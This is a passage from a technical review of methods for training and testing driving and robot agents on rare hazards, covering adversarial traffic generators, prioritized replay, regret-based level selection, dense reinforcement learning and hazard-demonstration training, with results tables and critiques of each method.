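This resembles the lowest-variance proposal, which samples paths in proportion to their natural probability times their loss, but the exponential can favour bad outcomes much more strongly. At a low temperature τ, the sampler selects almost only the worst path, while at a high one it stays close to ordinary traffic. Very low temperatures gave worse results in the experiments, probably because the adversary overwhelmed the agent early in training.

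ADV-0 alternates between the two players:

1. The generator proposes several paths for the other vehicle.
2. The program estimates the agent's return for each path by comparing it with the agent's recent trajectories, which requires no new simulation.
3. It makes low-return paths more likely in the generator, with a penalty for departing from the traffic model.
4. The agent trains against the updated generator, without weights that would restore the natural frequencies.

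The table shows crash rates averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five runs each. The five test settings are recorded traffic and four kinds of adversarial traffic, three of which come from other methods. CAT is an earlier method that searches for likely collisions.

| Training method | Recorded traffic | Average of five settings |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
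| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0, generator not updated | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0, generator updated | 15.9% | 24.0% |

ADV-0 lowered the average crash rate by 8 points, and updating the generator accounts for only 1.8 of them. The version with a fixed generator still adapts somewhat, because it uses the agent's recent behaviour to choose among the proposed paths.

The paper proves that the two players converge to an equilibrium, but only if each optimisation step is exact. It also gives a lower bound on the agent's return in real traffic, which is its return against the adversary minus

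(γ√2/(1 − γ)) · V_max · √D

Here γ is the discount factor, V_max the largest possible value, and D the average KL divergence of the generator from the traffic model. When γ = 0.99, even a divergence of 0.01 makes the subtracted term 14 times V_max, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The experimental evidence is stronger. On high-risk recordings held out from training, with other vehicles reacting to the agent, agents trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic alone.

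### Tracking or just more data?

An adaptive sampler also tends to provide more dangerous episodes, and any extra simulation used to fit it is extra data, so better results don't prove that the adaptation helped. On Paul and colleagues' four-legged robot, several fixed damage rates eventually worked as well as an adaptive one.

A fair test gives an adaptive sampler and a frozen copy the same total number of simulated episodes, including those used for fitting. ADV-0's comparison with and without generator updates comes close to this, but the updated generator is harder as well as more current. Even agents trained without the updates scored lower against it, with a return of 39.0 instead of 41.0. Training a new agent against a frozen copy of the final generator would help to separate the two effects. Another useful control would give a second agent the exact sequence of scenarios chosen for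 the first, so that only the first would train on scenarios chosen for its own weaknesses.

Niu and colleagues saved every policy and predictor and tested each policy on the scenarios selected by each predictor. Later policies did better on any given selection, but later selections were generally harder for any given policy, including selections made for the policies that came after it. This suggests that some scenarios were hard for every policy and that the predictors gradually selected more of them. If the predictors had mainly targeted weaknesses specific to the current policy, each policy should have struggled most with the selection made for it. The result fits Uesato and colleagues' assumption and suggests that the failure region in this library probably shrank more than it moved.

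A second test by Niu and colleagues is better evidence that the predictor can track changes in the agent's failures. They made a trained policy less sensitive to vehicles ahead on its left and refitted the predictor. The share of selected scenarios with a vehicle in that position rose from 17.2% for the intact policy to 27.9%. The test shows that the predictor can find a specific new weakness, but it doesn't show how much that speeds up learning.

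Measuring forgetting directly requires repeated tests of the same agent, such as running versions saved during training on a fixed set of old hazards. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that its agent completed 77% of the route in ordinary traffic, compared with 67% for CAT's agent, and concludes that its training reduces forgetting. But this compares two finished agents and doesn't show what either could do earlier in training, so the difference could have other causes.

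It takes new scenarios to tell whether an agent has learned more than the sampler's particular examples. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), training on generated failures cut the failure rate by 100% and 43% under two settings on the scenarios used to tune the method, and by 30% to 37.5% on separate scenarios. On the separate scenarios, the agent's mean acceleration also fell by about 98% and 131%, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving.

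## What do prioritized experience replay and level replay correct?

CLIC and ADV-0 choose the scenarios an agent will meet next, while replay methods choose what it revisits, either single steps stored in its memory or whole scenarios it has already played. The best-known replay method, prioritized experience replay, uses importance weights, but these only correct for how the algorithm samples from its own memory, so they do not fully correct for oversampled hazards.

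### Surprise as a priority

Many algorithms that learn values store recent transitions in a replay buffer. A transition records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games, kept its last million transitions and sampled them uniformly, using each about eight times. A rare event can then contribute to several updates, but it is still as rare in the updates as in the buffer.

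Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw surprising transitions more often. They measure surprise by the size of the TD error δ, the gap between the learning target and the current estimate. Ideally, the priority would be the amount the agent can still learn from a transition, and the TD error is a convenient substitute because the algorithm computes it anyway. If transition i has priority uᵢ, usually |δᵢ| plus a small constant, the probability of drawing it is

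P(i) = uᵢ^α / Σₖ uₖ^α

The exponent α (unrelated to the α in CVaR) sets how strongly sampling favors high-priority transitions. With α = 0 the draws are uniform, and with α = 1 they are proportional to priority. Another version sets each transition's priority to one divided by its rank, which makes sampling less sensitive to extreme errors.

Uneven draws change the values that the estimates converge to, so each update has a weight:

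wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

N is the number of transitions in the buffer. With β = 1, the weight is the uniform probability, 1/N, divided by the actual sampling probability, which fully corrects for the non-uniform sampling. The algorithm then divides every weight by the largest, so that weights never enlarge an update. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same formulas for training language models.

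Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it steadily to 1 by the end of training. They expect a small bias to do little harm early on, because the policy, the states it visits and the learning targets are still changing. Unbiased updates matter most near the end, when the estimates should converge to the right values.

### One surprising transition in a thousand

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 transitions, one with priority 100 and the rest with priority 1. With α = β = 1, the algorithm draws the high-priority transition with probability 100/1,099, or 9.1%, and gives it a weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.091), or 0.011. Multiplying the probability by the weight gives 0.001, which is the transition's probability under uniform sampling.

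| β | Weight relative to an ordinary transition | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

In general, a transition's influence is proportional to u^(α(1 − β)). With Schaul and colleagues' starting values for this version, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the surprising transition would count about five times as much as an ordinary one. The two would count equally by the end of training, when β reaches 1.

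Sampling the high-error transition often and then reducing its weight lowers noise. Under uniform sampling, 97% of batches of 32 would leave it out, and in the others it would change the estimate a hundred times as much as an ordinary transition. With α = β = 1, the product of weight and TD error is 1.1 for every transition. If the gradients of the value estimate are about equally long, this sampling distribution gives the lowest-variance estimate of an average over the buffer. Schaul and colleagues add that many small steps suit a neural network better than one large step, because a gradient is only reliable close to the current parameters.

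On 57 Atari games, prioritized replay raised the median score of an improved version of DQN from 111% to 128%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%. However, the algorithm clipped all rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, so a catastrophic penalty would have counted no more than an ordinary one. Each game's score also came from a single training run. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* that no prioritized version consistently beat uniform replay in their control tasks.

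### What the buffer can't tell the algorithm

The weights restore uniform sampling of the buffer, not the natural distribution. Suppose the simulator raises a hazard's probability from 0.001 per step to 0.1, as in the earlier example of a failing network link. About 100 of the 1,000 transitions in the buffer then contain the hazard. Even with β = 1, these transitions hold 10% of the total weight, and the agent learns for a world where the hazard is a hundred times too common. Correcting this takes a second ratio:

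weight = p(x)/q(x) · 1/(N · P(i))

Here x is the condition the simulator drew at that step. The first ratio, which is 0.01 for a hazard transition, brings the hazard's share back to 0.1%. If the simulator's proposal changes during training, the program has to store q(x) with each transition, because the current proposal may give a different value.

Schaul and colleagues suggest setting a transition's replay priority to its TD error multiplied by an importance ratio when an older policy collected the data. The same priority would suit data from a biased simulator, because replay would favour transitions whose TD errors remain large after weighting.

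Replay also can't provide experience of a hazard that the agent never encountered. Schaul and colleagues assume that they can't control what is in the buffer. In their test problem, an agent has to choose the right action up to 16 times in a row to earn a reward, and one wrong action ends the episode. They filled the buffer with every possible sequence of actions, so it always contained exactly one success. Prioritized replay then needed far fewer updates than uniform replay, and orders of magnitude fewer on larger versions of the problem. But an agent acting at random in the largest version would need about 65,000 episodes on average to produce that success.

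A replay buffer can lose its examples of a hazard that the agent has already met. If the hazard occurs once in ten million steps, a buffer of the last million transitions will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps unsafe transitions in a separate buffer, so that the network that predicts danger keeps training on old failures as the policy improves. Drawing from this buffer more often than failures occur can make the predicted risk too high, unless importance weights correct for it.

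### Replaying whole levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) applies the idea to complete scenarios. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze, that a program generates from a random seed. The algorithm, PLR, replays a level by running the current policy on it again instead of reusing old transitions. PLR needs to be able to reload a level from its seed, but doesn't need to know how the generator works or how probable each level is.

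After an episode of T steps, PLR scores the level by the average size of the agent's value errors:

score = (1/T) · Σₜ |Aₜ|

where Aₜ is a discounted sum of the TD errors from step t onwards. It then chooses which old level to replay from a mixture:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score favours higher-ranked levels, and P_stale favours levels in proportion to the number of episodes since their last visit. A level's score becomes outdated as the agent learns, because it was measured under an earlier policy. P_stale ensures that PLR eventually measures every level again. With the settings for the main experiments, P_score gives 99.9% of its probability to the top-ranked level, which means much of the variety in sampled levels has to come from P_stale. PLR beat uniform sampling only when it used both terms.

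In the main experiments, agents trained on 200 generated levels from each of 16 video games. On new levels, the PLR agents scored 28% higher on average than agents trained with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in ten games.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced value error with estimates of regret, which is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the agent's return. A level where a crash is unavoidable has zero regret, so in principle the algorithm won't spend time on it. Their robust PLR also differs from the original PLR in that it plays new levels only to score them, and updates the policy only on high-scoring levels replayed from a buffer. On copies of Formula 1 tracks, robust PLR did significantly better than the original PLR, although it learned from only half of its episodes.

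Robust PLR discards data because of a theorem. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the choice of levels can do better against the other, the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret over all levels. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that nothing guarantees that training will reach this point, and that the method depends entirely on which levels the generator produces. If the generator produces a level once in a million draws, robust PLR takes as long to find it as any other method that uses the same generator. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a variant, ACCEL, that also makes small random changes to the levels it trains on, which helps it find similar levels once it has found a rare one.

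Neither version of PLR corrects for natural frequencies. For example, the delivery robot's shortcut from earlier costs 1, or 100 if a hidden hazard is present, and its safe route costs 3. The robot's regret is 97 if it takes the shortcut on a level with the hazard, and 2 if it takes the safe route on a level without it. To minimise its worst-case expected regret, it should take the shortcut with probability 2/99, which makes the expected regret about 1.96 on both levels. That probability is the same whether the hazard occurs once in a hundred trips or once in a billion.

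The criterion also doesn't distinguish between policies with the same worst case. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that regret on the other levels only has to stay below that of the worst ones. In the robot's case, a different and completely avoidable hazard with a regret of 1.9 could remain unsolved. The paper proposes keeping the policy's behaviour on the worst levels, minimising regret on the rest, and repeating until no levels are left.

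### SAMPLR and the black ice

SAMPLR, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds natural frequencies to robust PLR without using importance weights. The scoring still decides which track the agent drives on, and may choose a very icy one. At each step, the method

1. copies the exact physical state of the car into a second simulator,
2. redraws the hidden ice on the road ahead from its natural distribution, given the ice met so far,
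3. carries out the agent's action in the second simulator, and
4. updates the policy with the reward and next state from there.

In the experiment, each tile of a track had the same probability of black ice, which varied from track to track and averaged 6.25%. The agent couldn't see the ice. After 20 tiles without ice, the method's estimate would be that 2.8% of the remaining tiles were icy. If ten of those 20 tiles had been icy, the estimate would be 31%. The agent can therefore learn to slow down after hitting ice without assuming that every road is icy.

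The table gives average returns on Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs, with standard errors. "Natural ice" means that robust PLR chose the track's shape, but the ice always came from its natural distribution.

| Ice on the test track | Random tracks | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, natural ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
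| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the natural distribution, about one track in 2,000 has at least a 40% chance of ice on each tile. SAMPLR did much better than the other methods at that level of ice, without doing worse on ordinary tracks.

Plain robust PLR did worst in every row because it showed the agent less ice than random sampling did, not because it made the agent too cautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret grows with the return available on a track. Ice-free tracks offer more return, so the regret score favored them.

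SAMPLR avoids the long products of ratios that make importance weights unstable, but it has to simulate each training step twice. It also requires knowledge of the natural distribution and a simulator that can restart from any state. This test used an exact second simulator and exact estimates of the remaining ice, so it doesn't measure the errors that a learned model would introduce.

The correction applies to what happens after each action, given what the agent has seen so far. Icy histories still occur more often in training than in nature, but this matters only if the network is too small to respond to each history separately.

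### Do surprise and regret find hazards?

A score can only reflect what the agent has experienced. Robust PLR has to estimate regret because the best possible return on a level is unknown. One estimate, positive value loss, counts only results that are better than expected. The other, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), subtracts the agent's current value estimate from the best return it has had on the level.

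| Latest episode | Value estimate | Absolute value error | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no crash seen so far | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First crash | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, after several crashes | −40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Crash, after several others | −40 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Crash, as in every earlier episode | −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores are zero before the first crash, however dangerous the level is. Value error then rises immediately, while the two regret estimates do not rise until the agent has lowered its value estimates. If the crash happens in only one run out of 10,000, the algorithm also seldom replays the level because of its low score, which delays the first crash further. This is less of a problem if the seed fixes the hazard, because the agent can then encounter it on its first visit.

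The last row may be an unavoidable crash or one that the agent hasn't yet learned to avoid, and the scores would be the same in either case. Noise can also produce the same scores as a hazard. If the crash in the third and fourth rows depended on a coin flip that no action could influence, the scores wouldn't change, although the true regret would be zero.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) addresses noise in the priorities of single transitions. It sets priorities by epistemic uncertainty, the part of the agent's uncertainty that more data would remove, so a purely random reward loses its priority once the agent has learned its average. This worked in a simple choice task and a noisy grid world, and it beat a strong distributional method on Atari. These tests don't cover hidden hazards, which resemble noise in that each occurrence produces a large error even after the agent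 has learned the average loss exactly. The new priority would then stop favouring the hazard, which is reasonable only if the agent has seen enough cases to estimate the average reliably.

Sampling by prediction error works best when the rare cases are already in the data and aren't random. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the examples of five digits from a training set of handwritten digits. On a balanced test, sampling by error without importance weights gave better results than uniform sampling. It did nearly as well as training that counted each rare example a hundred times.

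*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak results of regret-based level selection to poor estimates of regret. It instead scores levels by learnability, s(1 − s), where s is the agent's success rate. In a robot navigation task, this improved the average success rate on the worst α% of levels, for a wide range of α, though all the methods did about equally well across all levels. Scoring levels by their true failure rate worked as well, but only when the researchers removed unsolvable levels in advance. Otherwise, this method did poorly because it kept choosing those levels.

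*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that when the return is either 0 or 1, learnability equals its variance. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and is only 0.0001 when the agent fails once in 10,000 runs. Because it ignores the size of the loss, it would rank a frequent minor failure far above a rare disaster. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a hard but solvable case scores zero as long as the agent always fails. Its method instead trains a classifier to predict which cases are solvable.

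Two other recent proposals try to improve the regret estimate. *TRACED* (2025) adds to the estimate the error of a model that predicts the next state. This could flag an unfamiliar hazard the first time it occurs, but random events can also produce large errors. The paper's proof of a tighter error bound treats the upper limit on one part of the regret as that part's actual size, so the bound may not hold for every level.

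*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) presents an estimate that picks harder levels than positive value loss or MaxMC do. However, the estimate can give unsolvable levels high scores when the value function is overoptimistic. Measuring success rates directly would help, but according to the paper, this takes many more runs per level. Doing so on every level would be impractical for a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs.

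## What has concentrated hazard training achieved in driving and robotics?

Replay and regret scores select from situations that a simulator already produces. Several methods in driving and robotics also change the traffic or terrain itself, then concentrate learning on the few moments that matter. The best known, dense reinforcement learning, speeds up car testing, and only later work used the idea to make cars safer.

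### Hostile traffic for testing cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to expose the weaknesses of a self-driving car, but did not train the car itself. They took the natural distribution from models of recorded driving in Michigan, which give the probability of each manoeuvre by each surrounding vehicle every tenth of a second.

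Most of those moments teach the traffic nothing. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if no action by the surrounding vehicles changes the expected outcome, here the car's chance of crashing. Every action a then has the same value V(s), and the average contribution of the state to the policy gradient is

Σₐ π(a|s) · V(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The algorithm can therefore drop uncritical states without biasing the gradient. A program can't check every action in every state, so it uses a criticality measure, a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second. The gradient stays unbiased only if this measure flags every critical state.

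The algorithm then reconnects the remaining states. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into it. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would propagate the signal from the crash back through 28 uncritical steps, and most of their value estimates are still random early in training. The dense version updates each critical state from the next critical one, so the value estimate for the cut-in is updated directly from the one for the lane change.

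Feng and colleagues tested the filtering on its own by training eight vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible, once with all the data and once with only the critical states. The vehicles learned to cause crashes when training discarded the 99.3% of steps that weren't critical, but made no progress when it used all the data. This is good evidence for the filtering, but the test used no importance weights because the vehicles only had to find failures.

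### Learning a proposal for traffic

Estimating the crash rate requires traffic in which dangerous manoeuvres occur in the right proportions. Feng and colleagues use a neural network to set only the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a specific hostile manoeuvre. That vehicle's other manoeuvres keep their natural proportions, and all other vehicles drive naturally.

The importance weights stay manageable over long trips because most steps have a weight of exactly 1. At 30 m/s, a 25 km trip takes more than 8,000 steps. The algorithm skipped 99.76% of steps on trips of that length, leaving about 20 where the traffic could be hostile.

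The network's reward comes straight from the variance of the crash estimate. Let 1_A equal 1 if the episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and let w_π be the episode's weight under the traffic being trained. If a different proposal b collected the episode, with weight w_b, then

E_π[1_A · w_π²] = E_b[1_A · w_π · w_b]

The left side is the part of the variance that depends on the proposal, so the reward is −1_A · w_π · w_b.

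This reward can fail if the traffic being trained also collects the data. The reward penalises only crashes, so the network can improve its score by avoiding the crashes with large weights. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the traffic caused more and more crashes, yet the estimated crash rate was too low. They therefore collected all the training data with fixed traffic that attempts the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

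The table shows how many tests each approach needs for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% around the crash rate.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
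| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles transmitted to its software by radio. With the full driver models, a track test would still have taken around 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues switched to simpler models of traffic. The 100,000-fold speed-up on the tracks applies to that simpler traffic, and about 1,000 to 2,000 times is a better guide for realistic traffic. These figures also leave out the training of the traffic, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same trained traffic sped up tests of a second driving system about 1,000 times without retraining, so engineers can train it once and use it to test several cars.

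### A direct check of the weights

Feng and colleagues tested their importance weights on the 400 m highway by running 234 million episodes in natural traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, at 3.2 per 1,000 episodes compared with 1.6 per 10 million. After weighting, the rates of each crash type, the impact speeds and the near misses agreed with the results from natural traffic within the precision of the test.

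The natural run limits that precision because, at this crash rate, it would contain only about 37 crashes. Its estimate of the total is therefore uncertain by about 16%, and its estimates for single types of crash are even less certain. The comparison would show whether an estimate was wrong by a factor of two, but not whether it was 10% too low.

Crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes carried different weights. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough instead of 91,000. The variation in weights therefore meant that about ten times as many tests were needed, though the overall reduction was still large.

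The results also depend on the assumed traffic. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, and they suggest that data on conditions such as weather could extend the method.

### Training the car itself

The car in these tests did not learn from its crashes. Feng, Zhu and colleagues added that learning in 2026 with *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*. According to He and colleagues, the method selects avoidable crashes and near misses, concentrates training on the informative states in them, and re-evaluates the data by simulating how an episode would have gone under different choices (counterfactual simulation). A specialist policy trained on the result by reinforcement learning takes over from the car's usual driving policy when the estimated risk is high.

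Near misses are more common than crashes, so including them eases what Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. The takeover rule limits how much specialised training can harm ordinary driving, but it also makes the car's safety depend on recognising danger in time.

A University of Michigan press release, *Self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (2026), reports a safety improvement of up to 90%. This best-case figure reflects the combined effect of the data, the specialist and the takeover rule, so it can't show whether importance weights helped.

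### A specialist for risky situations

He and colleagues applied the same plan to five robot tasks. They varied the ground under a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, and pushed on simulated robot arms in ManiSkill. In the other three tasks, they varied the starting scene. Two of these were LIBERO and RoboTwin, which are collections of simulated manipulation tasks, and in the third a real arm had to put a banana on a plate.

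Each round of training has four stages:

1. The current policy runs in many scenarios, and a small network called the criticality model learns from the outcomes to predict which scenarios end in failure.
2. A proposal based on those predictions selects scenarios for new training data.
3. A copy of the policy, the specialist, trains on batches redrawn from that data in proportion to p/q.
4. A gate decides when the specialist acts and when the original policy does.

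Despite the "world model" in the paper's title, the criticality model doesn't predict what will happen next. It only ranks scenarios by risk. With N candidate scenarios and a score κ that grows with predicted risk, the proposal is

q(s) = (1 − ε) · κ(s)/Σκ + ε/N

The second term makes this a defensive mixture. In ManiSkill, the candidates at each moment are 1,331 pushes, ε is 0.01, and κ is the exponential of three times the risk score. Ignoring the small uniform part, the riskiest push is therefore at most about 20 times as likely as the safest. This bias compounds over many steps, so once an episode's accumulated weight falls below 0.01, the program goes back to sampling all pushes equally.

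For LIBERO, RoboTwin and the real arm, the specialist learns by imitating expert demonstrations. The failures train only the criticality model, which selects the scenes whose demonstrations the specialist trains on. Training can use its normal loss function because the batches are redrawn.

It may seem pointless to collect more hazards and then undo the emphasis. The gain comes from having different hazards. Suppose a pool contains N independent-looking examples whose gradients have an average correlation of ρ. Compared with N copies of one example, the variance of the average gradient is multiplied by

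(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With ten examples, this is 0.1 if the gradients are uncorrelated and 0.55 if their correlation is 0.5. He et al. didn't measure the correlation for their robots, so the size of this benefit is unknown. In RoboTwin, the 5,000 episodes selected using the proposal included only 2,574 different ones.

They also didn't test whether high-risk scenes have large gradients, which the best proposal for training requires. The link between risk and gradient size is especially uncertain for imitation, where the gradient depends on how badly the policy copies the expert. A policy can copy an expert poorly and still succeed, and it can fail in a scene where no action would have worked.

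### How much did the robots improve?

The table compares failure rates. "Random data" means further training on scenarios chosen without the criticality model. The next column shows results for that policy with the same kind of gate added.

| Task | Original policy | Random data | Random data with gate | Specialist alone | Specialist with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, failures per 10,000 | 3.58 | 3.57 | 3.38 | – | 1.47 |
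| ManiSkill | 5.84% | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.08% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.68% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin | 14.4% | 20.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 13.3% |
| Real arm | 11.2% | 18.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

The full method has the lowest failure rate in every row, but some rows are much better evidence than others about training on hazards.

The cleanest comparison comes from ManiSkill, where the gate's threshold was zero, so the specialist always acted. The table slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the specialist trained for 17 rounds and the random-data policy for 12. After 12 rounds each, with the same optimiser settings, the specialist failed 2.34% of the time and the random-data policy 3.36%. Nearly all of that difference came from one of the two tasks, peg insertion, where the rates were 2.91% and 4.77%. In the other, cube stacking, they were 1.77% and 1.94%, a gap small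 enough to be chance with 25,000 trials each.

On the Go2, almost half of the improvement came from adjusting the gate rather than from training the specialist. Six rounds of training reduced failures from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000. He and colleagues then lowered the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, which let the same specialist act more often, and the rate fell to 1.47. They chose the new threshold on separate validation runs, so the gain is real. The random-data policy is a weak comparison because it had only three rounds and different training settings. In matched runs of hazard-heavy episodes, the final system succeeded in 681 where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded.

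The LIBERO and RoboTwin specialists beat the original policies only when a gate chose between the two. In the LIBERO-10 tasks, the specialist failed 4.2% of the time and the original policy 2.9%, but the gated pair failed 2.2% of the time because each policy handled starts that were difficult for the other. Part of this benefit comes from having two policies to choose from. In RoboTwin, adding the random-data policy behind a gate lowered the failure rate slightly, even though that policy was far worse than the original.

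The guided specialist's remaining advantage is uncertain on both LIBERO and RoboTwin. On LIBERO, it beat the gated random-data policy by 0.28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.67. On RoboTwin, the gate sent 124 of 1,000 episodes to the specialist, which fixed 19 failures and caused 8 new ones. If fixes and new failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. With the same gate, the random-data policy fixed 16 failures and caused 13.

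Both gates also read the exact positions of objects from the simulator. A robot in a kitchen would have to estimate those positions from its cameras, as the real arm did when it took eight coordinates from an image.

The largest apparent gain was on the real robot arm, and most of it appeared before gating. He and colleagues ran only 50 trials, concentrated on risky positions of the banana and the plate, and weighted the results back to the natural distribution, which gave an effective sample size of 12.4. The weighted failure rate fell from 8.5% for the gated random-data policy to 3.7% for the full method, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 9.9 percentage points. The criticality model was trained on only 99 episodes, with none held out to check its predictions.

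Comparing methods at equal numbers of training steps also leaves out some of the data this method requires. The LIBERO specialist trained on about 1,000 selected demonstrations, but the criticality model that selected them required outcomes from 40,000 generated scenes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the importance weights used in training. The study by He and colleagues also didn't test keeping the first criticality model through all the rounds, so it doesn't show whether updating the model mattered. Even exact weights wouldn't have restored the natural objective on the Go2, because the training also favoured high-return episodes and penalised actions that preceded failures. Feng co-wrote this study and both dense-learning papers, so the three aren't independent tests of the idea.

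### Fewer collisions, slower driving

A car can have a low collision rate because it is reluctant to move. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a driving system on hidden hazards, such as a cyclist who emerges from behind a queue of cars, then measured both its collision rate and its reluctance to move.

OnCue inserts these hazards into recorded traffic and controls both when each hazard becomes visible and when it would reach a reference car. It searches up to 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe response to each one. A case counts as reactive if the car can still avoid the hazard after seeing it, and as anticipatory if the car would have needed to see it earlier. The safe manoeuvre with the least braking becomes a training demonstration.

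Ma and colleagues then trained an existing driving system, LatentDriver, on equal parts hazard demonstrations and ordinary recordings. They trained a control version for just as long on ordinary recordings alone. The table gives averages over three training runs. The first three measures come from 484 reactive cases kept out of training, and the last two from all 644 test cases.

| Measure | Before further training | Recordings only | Recordings and hazards |
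|---|---|---|---|
| Collided with the hazard | 73.3% | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Responded safely | 8.1% | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Arrived late or never triggered the hazard | 0.2% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| Hit another road user | 17.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Distance in 8 seconds with the hazard removed | 103 m | 71 m | 58 m |

Compared with the control, hazard training cut collisions by about 55 percentage points but raised safe responses by only 31, because some cars avoided the collision without passing the test. In more than a quarter of cases, the car fell behind the reference car's schedule or never reached the point where a waiting pedestrian or cyclist would set off. When there was no hazard, the hazard-trained car covered 13 m (18%) less ground than the control. Further training on recordings had already caused a larger drop from the original 103 m.

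Slower driving doesn't explain all of the safety gain. When Ma and colleagues left out every case in which either version was late or didn't trigger the hazard, the reduction in collisions was still 54 points. It was 35 points in the roughly 115 cases per training run where the hazard-trained car travelled at least as far as the control with the hazard removed. These cases aren't typical, because the control was unusually slow in some of them, but they still suggest that the system learned to avoid some hazards without driving more slowly.

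Collision rates alone would have been a poor guide here, because a driver can lower them just by slowing down. In tests where drivers had to anticipate hidden pedestrians, a simple rule-based driver crashed every time. A version that just drove more slowly crashed in 12% of cases, but covered 24 m in four seconds instead of 41 m.

The car may slow down because hidden hazards make up half of its training examples. As the delivery robot's shortcut showed, the best response to a hazard that the agent can't see depends on how common it is. A driver who expects a cyclist behind every second queue of cars should go slowly past all of them. Demonstrations for anticipatory cases could add to the slowdown, since they may show the car braking while the road ahead still looks clear. Stopping in the training data doesn't seem to be the cause, because both the safety gain and the lost distance remained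 when Ma and colleagues removed the parts in which the car stood still.

Importance weights or a smaller share of hazards might therefore recover some of the lost speed. The experiment doesn't test either remedy, because it only compares training without hazard demonstrations to training with their share fixed at one half.

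## What happens when a hazard does not have the assumed form?

OnCue's car learned to avoid cyclists who emerge from behind a queue because its designers had decided to look for hidden road users. Every sampling method depends on a similar assumption about which event to look for, which variables to include or what shape the proposal distribution has. When the real hazard doesn't fit that assumption, the results can look sound even though they omit an entire type of failure.

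### How much must the operator know?

| What the operator must know about the hazard | Examples | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The event and its natural rate | REASA, *FIRE* | Any event the operator didn't name |
| The event but not its rate | OnCue | The same, and how cautious the agent should be |
| The variables that matter | CeSoR, O'Kelly and colleagues' highway test | Combinations that the chosen family of proposals can't favour |
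| Only a simulator and a definition of failure | Flow and diffusion samplers | Failures that the search never reaches |

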